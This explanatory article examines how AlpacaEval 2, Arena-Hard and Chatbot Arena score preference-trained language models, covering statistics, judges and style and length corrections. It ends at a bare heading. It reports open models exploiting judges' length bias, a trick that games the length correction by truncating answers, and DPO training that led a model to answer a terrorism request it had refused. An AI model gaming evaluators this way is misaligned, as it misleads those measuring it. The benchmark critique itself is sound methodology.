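# How reliable AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena are as tests of alignment methods

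## What chat benchmarks are meant to show about an alignment method

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena are benchmarks for language models that answer people's questions in conversation. A language model judges the answers in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, while visitors to a website vote on them in Chatbot Arena. An alignment method is training that developers apply after a model's basic training to make its answers fit what people want. Researchers who propose a new method often cite higher scores on these benchmarks as their main evidence that it works. How much those scores prove depends on how the benchmarks produce them and on assumptions that researchers usually leave unstated.

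### From pretraining to preference training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This gives the model broad knowledge but does not teach it to use that knowledge reliably well. For example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

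Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and after that on preference data. Each item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Preference data is useful because people can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an excellent one. But the preferences need not come from people, so the label "human preference" can mislead. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraFeedback, the dataset behind most of the experiments below, as 63,967 prompts with four answers each, rated by GPT-4. A researcher who trains on UltraFeedback and tests on AlpacaEval 2 therefore relies on a language model's preferences for both training and testing.

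Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the method that most newer ones try to beat. Before it, developers typically fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high reward. Rafailov and colleagues replaced both steps with one loss function. Let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the gain in an answer's log probability since this training began. The loss is then

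$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the frozen copy.

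SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, drops the frozen copy. It scores an answer by its average log probability per token, $a(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) / |y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and demands that the preferred answer lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a(y_w) - a(y_l)) - \gamma\big)\right]$$

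Meng and colleagues were responding to a mismatch in DPO, which compares the model with a frozen copy during training, although the model generates answers without that copy. They found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs.

### Comparing answers in pairs

The result of alignment is harder to test than arithmetic because a request for travel advice or a cover letter has countless good answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can collect enough reference answers to cover them. Researchers therefore take two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Human preference here means a person's reply to that question. Asking enough people is slow and expensive, so researchers began using LLM judges, which are language models prompted to say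 which answer is better or to grade a single answer (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*).

To make scores comparable, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard set every tested model against the same opponent, the baseline model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the tested model's answer beats the baseline's. In the notation of Dubois and colleagues, with $z_m$ and $z_b$ for the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$, and $f$ for the judge's verdict (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, or a probability in between):

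$$\text{winrate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

A model that matches the baseline scores 50%.

The prompts are only a sample of what people might ask, so every win rate carries sampling error. This error is expressed as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions with fresh prompts, it would contain the true win rate 95% of the time. For a win rate $p$ (as a fraction) on $n$ prompts, the standard error is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the interval extends about two standard errors either way. At a win rate of 50%, the interval is roughly ±3.5 percentage points for AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, and about ±4.4 for Arena-Hard, which has 500. Two methods tested on the same prompts share part of this error, so the gap between them can be more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

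### Comparing rankings

To check an automatic benchmark against human votes, researchers rank the same models both ways and measure how well the rankings agree. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation. With $n$ models, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give -1. Take five invented models:

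| Model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank by votes | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so one swap between neighbours lowers $\rho$ from 1 to $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

With more models, the same mistake barely lowers the correlation. Dubois and colleagues had 38 models that appeared in both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. If a benchmark ranked 38 models but swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, its correlation with the true ranking would still be 0.996. This matters for alignment methods because the typical comparison is between two versions of one model that sit close together, and a high correlation over a long list of very different models is little evidence that a benchmark can rank such a pair correctly.

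### A short history

The use of chat benchmarks to test alignment methods took shape in 2023. AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford, and AlpacaFarm, a simulator that let researchers test preference training with a language model in place of human annotators. MT-Bench, from the same year, has 80 questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

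MT-Bench scores vary too little to compare training methods. When Meng and colleagues tested ten versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct (the starting model and nine preference-trained variants), all ten scored between 6.7 and 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, the same ten ranged from 26.0% to 44.7%.

AlpacaEval had a different weakness, in that it did not correct for its judge's preferences about length and style. Its designers randomised the order of the two answers but left these preferences in because human annotators had shown similar ones. Dubois and colleagues argue that once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit these preferences far more than they could have with human judges. In 2024, they introduced the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It is now the main metric of AlpacaEval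 2. Arena-Hard followed the same year, with 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts.

Chatbot Arena developed alongside these as a project at Berkeley. By 2024 it had gathered more than 1.5 million votes on over 100 models. Its creators, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in *Chatbot Arena*. The project later became a company, LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

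### What method papers claim

For example, Meng and colleagues' abstract puts SimPO's lead over DPO at as much as 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Each figure is the largest lead from four experiments on that benchmark. In the table below, "base" means a pretrained model that Meng and colleagues fine-tuned themselves before the preference training, and "instruct" means the developer's finished chat model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and all figures are percentages.

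| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO leads in all eight comparisons, which is more persuasive than a lead in any one of them. The smallest lead, 1.2 points on Arena-Hard, amounts to six prompts out of 500.

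The form of argument has barely changed since. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes one term of the DPO loss. When the frozen copy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, the method treats the copy as neutral, so that training does not weaken while the model still ranks the rejected answer higher. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, judged by the same version of GPT-4 Turbo that Meng and colleagues used two years earlier.

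Some papers base their claims on small differences in score. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) claims a new state of the art among the methods it compares, partly because its method's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate is 25.15%, against 24.60% for DPO. That gap is four or five prompts out of 805, about a third of the standard error of either score. The paper also reports a 2.6-point lead over SimPO on Arena-Hard, or 13 prompts.

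Results also vary between research groups, which adds to the noise from sampling error. Three groups have trained both DPO and SimPO on the base version of Llama 3 8B with the same two public datasets. Meng and colleagues found SimPO ahead by 3.8 points on the length-controlled win rate, Yuan and colleagues by 6.4, and Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, by 0.5. DPO's score ranged from 18.2% to 24.3% across the three. Tuning probably accounts for much of this variation (Meng and colleagues call it crucial for every method they tried), so a new method's lead over a competitor partly reflects how well its inventors tuned the competitor.

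### Three inferences behind the claim

Even if the gain is real and would survive a rerun, it is only a gain in one model's judgments of answers to a few hundred prompts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, carefully interpret a higher length-controlled win rate as "improved judged performance". To conclude that the method makes better models, we also need the judge to agree with people, people's votes to track the quality of answers, and chat quality to reflect the model's overall quality.

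Judges cannot all agree with people, because they disagree with one another, sometimes about whether training helped at all. OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 Turbo version that served as Arena-Hard's original judge, so Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to re-score the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released. In the original results for Llama 3 8B base, the starting model scored 3.3%, DPO 15.9% and SimPO 23.4%. Under GPT-4.1, the starting model scored 26.4%, SimPO 20.1% and DPO 16.3%, and all eight preference-trained versions scored below the starting model. This is a single preprint without human votes, and the starting model's jump from 3.3% to 26.4% is large enough that something besides the judge may have changed, but the two sets of results cannot both match what people would say.

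Qu and colleagues responded by leaving Arena-Hard out of their main results and relying on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. They reasonably say that nobody can now reproduce the original protocol, but the retired model is also AlpacaEval 2's standard judge. *AERO* (2026) describes a similar choice, with AlpacaEval 2 kept as the primary outside test. When GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard, the competing methods' confidence intervals overlapped heavily after an adjustment for length and formatting, and the untrained model ranked above two of the trained ones. If authors can demote a benchmark after it fails to separate their method from the rest, its agreement in other papers is weaker evidence.

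A judge that reproduced human votes perfectly would also reproduce their flaws. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may respond to surface features and miss things that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to spot a confident error. If half the voters share a misconception, an answer that repeats it may well win their votes.

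AlpacaEval 2 scores themselves give reason to doubt that a model that does better at chat is better overall. Meng and colleagues list a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% for a SimPO-trained Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, against 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scores 44.7%, ten points above Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Meng and colleagues claim only that the Gemma model is the strongest open model under 10 billion parameters. Tsai and colleagues conclude that a small model's win over a larger sibling on this metric "is not by itself evidence of a better algorithm".

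Preference training can also cause damage that a chat benchmark does not measure. Chen and colleagues recount a case from Razin and colleagues (2025) in which a small Gemma model at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation might infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training. The loss function only makes one answer more probable relative to another, so both can become less probable while a third, unwanted answer becomes more probable. Yuan and colleagues ran six further tests, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics, and found that their method did as well as or better than the methods they compared it with, but none of these tests measures whether a model still refuses a dangerous request.

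## How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Researchers check automatic benchmarks against Chatbot Arena, so its scores matter even for papers whose models people never vote on. Those scores depend both on the votes and on the platform operators' choices about which models to pair, which votes to count and what to adjust for.

### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor to the website types any prompt. Two models answer side by side, and the visitor learns which models they are only after voting. The visitor can pick either answer, click "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models before deciding. Each comparison is called a battle. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of grades because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same grading scale.

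In its 2024 design, Chatbot Arena favoured pairs of models for which one more vote would most reduce uncertainty, rather than pairing models uniformly at random. Chiang and colleagues simulated this rule using model strengths estimated from 213,576 past votes. The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing, but it needed only about 5% fewer votes for the overall scores. By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to give more battles to public models with higher scores and greater uncertainty, partly so that visitors would get good answers. Under the policy, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and developers can test unreleased models under anonymous labels.

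The company discards some votes before it computes scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its July 2025 filter for heavily repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name. Since September 2025, the company has also dropped votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

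Careless voters are hard to catch without also flagging normal ones. Chiang and colleagues tested a filter on 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal users. A strict setting caught 13 of the careless users and wrongly flagged one normal user, while a looser one caught 21 and wrongly flagged eight.

### From votes to scores

A simple win rate would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor $m$ a single strength $\xi_m$ and predicts every result from the difference between two strengths:

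$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. For vote $t$, let $H_t$ be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, let $p_t$ be the predicted probability that it would win, and let $w_t$ be the weight of the vote. The fitted strengths minimise

$$-\sum_t w_t\left[H_t \log p_t + (1 - H_t)\log(1 - p_t)\right]$$

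This is a logistic regression. The Arena score is the fitted strength multiplied by $400/\ln 10$, plus a constant, which puts it on a scale like that of chess ratings. (People often call it an Elo score, after the chess system that the leaderboard used at first.) A model that leads another by $d$ points should win this share of their battles:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Expected win share |
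|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every score would change no prediction, so we can judge a score of 1,460 only by comparing it with other models' scores.

The win rates that Chiang and colleagues published allow a rough check of the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 68% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a lead of about 131 points. That version had a win rate of 59% against Claude 2.1, a lead of about 63 points. The model adds the two leads, so it predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Claude 2.1 about 75% of the time. The actual win rate was 76% over 3,053 battles. The prediction is less accurate for Mistral Medium, which was even with the same version of GPT-4 and so should also have beaten Claude 2.1 about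 59% of the time. Its win rate was 50% over 382 battles, though some of that gap may be noise.

One number per model can't describe every match-up perfectly, so the opponents a model faces can shift its score as well as affect the score's precision. The weights $w_t$ are meant to limit this shift. A vote counts for less the more often its pair of models has met, so the score approximates how a model would do if all pairs met equally often. In July 2025, the company revised its weighting, which widened the confidence intervals. Such choices can affect the order of the models. The University of Michigan (2025) reports that its researchers compared four ranking methods and found that the method and its implementation can change the results from the same votes.

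Tied votes fit awkwardly into a model of wins and losses. The formula above works for any $H_t$ between 0 and 1, so a tie can be entered as 0.5, which pulls the two chatbots' strengths together. But a visitor who clicks "both are bad" cannot lower both scores, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between them. A chatbot could therefore rank first even if visitors found most of its answers poor, as long as they found the other chatbots' answers worse. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) adds a separate term for ties and reports that this fits the platform's votes significantly better.

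### From scores to ranks

Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval. Until July 2025, the company calculated these by resampling the votes many times and refitting the scores each time. It now uses a formula that gives almost the same intervals with far less computation.

In November 2025, Arena also changed how it reports ranks. Every model now has a raw rank, which is its place in the list of scores, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's.

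LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the December 2025 announcement of the open-source package that computes the leaderboard, includes an example based on real votes released in July 2025. The table shows five of the top ten models from that example and adds the rank spreads that the November rule would give if the ranking included only those ten.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
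| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 3 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 4 | 2–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061 | 1055–1067 | 10 | 6–10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place is statistically secure, but its 26-point lead over the next model means that it would win only about 54 of every 100 battles between them. Even against Gemini 2.5 Flash, in tenth place, it would win only about 59.

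Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This definition is so loose that it would count o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as tied here, although o3's whole interval lies above Flash's. Ranks from 2024 need even more care because Chiang and colleagues' formula gave each model only its best possible rank. Several models could therefore share second place, and a developer who claimed that place was quoting the favourable end of the range.

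The main obstacle to telling two versions of one model apart is the number of votes needed. In direct battles without ties, it takes nearly 800 votes to distinguish a 25-point lead from no lead at the usual 95% level. A 10-point lead takes about 4,800, and a 5-point lead about 19,000. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and with that many its score is still uncertain by roughly 22 points either way, even if its opponents' strengths are known exactly.

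### Style control

In August 2024, the platform's operators tried to separate what answers say from how they look. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the leaderboard, added four features to the regression: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature $k$, the regression uses the relative difference between answers $A$ and $B$,

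$$z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

where $f_{k,A}$ is, for example, the length of answer $A$. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional: 520 tokens against 500 is almost nothing, while 40 against 20 is a lot. The prediction becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The coefficients $\gamma_k$ absorb the estimated effect of style, and the strengths $\xi$ are what remains.

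Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does in such regressions, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation would beat an equally strong model's answer 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

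The adjustment left the top model in place but moved several others a long way:

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These are the old best-case ranks, so a model can jump several places without a large change in score. LMSYS names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

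Style control is meant to remove a confounder. Style affects votes and differs between models, but it isn't the quality we want to measure. LMSYS imagines one model that gives correct, terse answers and another that gives weaker ones in long, flowery, well-formatted prose. If the second wins more votes, the scores are a poor guide to which model is right more often. A training method could raise a model's score in the same way, just by teaching it to write longer answers.

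But formatting is also part of communicating well. Someone following a recipe may find numbered steps easier to use than a paragraph, and can reasonably vote for them. LMSYS accepts that, for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". The unadjusted score is therefore better evidence that visitors prefer a model's answers as they are, while the adjusted score is better, though imperfect, evidence that they prefer the content.

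The adjustment for style is imperfect because nobody assigned the styles at random. Working through a problem step by step may make a model's answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression can then attribute some of the effect of accuracy to length. The adjustment also misses any aspect of style that the regression leaves out. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models had become more expressive.

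Style control was optional at first. It was evidently the default for ordinary chat by 26 August 2025, when the company made an exception for its search leaderboard and returned it to the plain Bradley-Terry model. Scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore adjust for different things, and a paper that cites one should specify which version it used.

### Who votes, and on what

An Arena score summarises the votes of people who chose to visit the site and wrote their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected these people to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. They also warned that prompts on a chat website may not resemble professional or specialised use, and that their study measured helpfulness but not safety.

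Chatbot Arena's data up to January 2024 came from about 90,000 users. English accounted for 77% of conversations and Chinese for 5%. Most conversations were short, with an average of 1.3 turns. Automatically grouping the prompts by topic produced 600 clusters, none larger than about 1% of the total. The 16 largest included wordplay, poetry, requests for jokes, web development, cooking and medical questions. By mid-2024, coding made up 19% of the votes.

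This mix of topics affects how large the gaps between models look. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. The samples are tiny and the judge is a language model, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A method that improves a model's code could raise its score by a lot or a little, depending on how many visitors ask for code.

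Chiang and colleagues also tested whether visitors vote as experts would. Berkeley graduate students, serving as the experts, rejudged 160 battles that visitors had voted on between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They didn't know which model wrote each answer, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Visitors agreed with an expert in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

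Chance could explain much of that agreement, because GPT-4 Turbo won 76% to 81% of the time among visitors and 83% to 89% among experts. If there were no ties, visitors and experts voting independently at those rates would agree 67% to 75% of the time. In one of the four comparisons, the real agreement was slightly below that level. The check supports the overall result, since both groups favoured GPT-4 Turbo, although its lead was smaller among visitors. It doesn't test how well visitors separate two models of similar strength.

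The platform has since added rankings for harder prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes seven criteria for selecting them, including specificity, domain knowledge and the need for technical accuracy. About a third of all prompts now count as hard. In November 2025, the company introduced a stricter category called Arena Expert, which covers 5.5% of prompts. It selects these prompts for their depth of reasoning and specificity, so the people voting on them may not have professional credentials. The company also introduced eight occupational categories, such as law, medicine and mathematics.

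Two models can rank in the opposite order on a narrower category of prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models in December 2025, with style control on. Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts (1465 to 1460), but Opus led by 105 on expert prompts (1545 to 1440). At those gaps, Opus would lose slightly more than half of their battles on general prompts and win about 65% on expert prompts. Models that reason at length before answering had a median change of +15 points on expert prompts, compared with -9 for the rest.

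By 29 June 2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users. The company's vote counts cover images, video, search and web development as well as text. For the text leaderboard alone, MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a software vendor's guide and not an ideal source, gives 5.8 million votes on 339 models in April.

Since March 2026, the site has also turned 10% of its ordinary chats with one model into battles, and votes from these battles have counted towards the scores since May. The battles involve longer and harder prompts, more coding and an earlier conversation as context. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model they had been chatting with, so it added a term to the regression for each bias. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in July it launched a ranking that takes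 factual accuracy into account, followed by AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models built from past votes.

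## How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compute a score

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge instead of Chatbot Arena's human voters, and they compare every model with a fixed baseline instead of a changing set of opponents. Scoring a model this way cost about $10 to $25 in 2024 and required no human votes. However, the score depends on one set of prompts, one baseline model and one judge, and replacing any of these can change it by more than the gaps reported in papers on alignment methods.

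### AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 English instructions, which its designers chose to represent what people typed into Alpaca's public web demo. Dubois and colleagues describe them as relatively simple. GPT-4 Preview (11/06), the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the baseline answers and also judges every pair of answers.

The judge receives the instruction and the two answers, with the answers in random order. The benchmark records the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions, the win rate is 60%, although the judge favours the tested model on two of the three. A training method can therefore raise the win rate without changing any verdict, if it makes the judge more confident about answers that already won.

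### The length-control regression

Longer answers tend to raise the raw win rate. To estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's recorded preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

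The model term is the difference in overall strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$.

The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation $s$ of that difference, then applies tanh. Tanh flattens out towards 1 and -1, so the first extra paragraph matters more than the fifth. Each tested model has its own coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$, which sets how much length matters.

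In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how strongly the tested model's results depend on that difficulty. For example, the baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks, and this term keeps such differences from distorting the estimates of the other two terms.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model leaves the older scores unchanged. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions:

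$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

Take an invented model with a model term of -0.5 and a length coefficient of 0.6, on three instructions:

| Instruction | Extra length, in standard deviations | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win | Predicted win, length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
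| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.3 | 56% | 45% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.58 | -0.4 | 42% | 29% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Average | | | | 49% | 41% |

Before the correction the model looks about as good as the baseline. Its length-controlled win rate is 41%.

The result still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 41% into 59%. Dividing the raw win rate by length would break both properties.

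But the last column of the table holds predictions about answers that no model wrote, rather than judgments. These predictions are most reliable for a model whose answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's, because the regression is then fitted to some real comparisons between answers of about equal length. If a model nearly always writes much more than the baseline, the regression has to extrapolate.

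### The verbosity test

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by adding a line to the prompt that asked for either a concise answer or "as much detail as possible". The figures are win rates in percent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: length-controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: length-controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
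| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

One line in the prompt moved the baseline model's raw score by 41 points. Length control cut that shift to about 10 points. Across the models, it also reduced the spread relative to each model's score from about 25% to 10%.

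The correction's benefit is uneven when measured in percentage points. Mixtral's range shrank from 10.9 points to 0.7, but the range for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. Some of the remaining movement may be legitimate, since a detailed answer can include something useful that a brief one leaves out.

Even so, asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its length-controlled win rate by 5 points. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO led DPO by 4.4 points on the instruct version of Llama 3 8B. A length-controlled gain of that size doesn't by itself show that training did more than a line in the prompt could have.

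The correction changed the leaderboard a lot, and the models that lost places were mostly open models trained on preferences. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, which picked the best of 16 answers to each instruction, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers were on average 28% longer than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues note that this pattern fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the benchmark's length bias.

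Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted 25.9% at equal length. Penalizing large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length, which lowered the score to 12.2%. That is still more than three times the raw win rate. Anyone checking a surprising result should therefore also read the answers and compare the raw win rate.

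### How BenchBuilder chose Arena-Hard's prompts

Arena-Hard's prompts were written by visitors to Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, the automated pipeline that picked them. The pipeline started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and anything not in English. It then converted each remaining prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped similar prompts into about 4,000 topics.

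GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of these seven qualities it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The question "Who was the president of the US in 1975" has four of them, and a request for a program that counts the faces in every frame of a video has all seven.

The pipeline dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five. (Arena's launch post gives a stricter cutoff for topics, an average of at least six.) More than 500 topics remained. Li and colleagues drew 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each.

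A prompt can miss only one of the seven criteria, which excludes most of what visitors ask. When GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with the same criteria, only 17.9% met six or more. The criteria also favour technical work. A request for a love poem may call for creativity, but it is unlikely to need technical accuracy or problem-solving.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 200 prompts with the majority view of three other language models and found 85.6% agreement, but no person checked the labels in this validation. Comparisons of models' answers are better evidence that the selection is useful. GPT-4's win rate over Llama 2 70B rose with the number of points a prompt had, and two other pairs of models showed a similar trend, so hard prompts do seem to show differences between models more clearly than easy ones.

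### From graded verdicts to an Arena-Hard score

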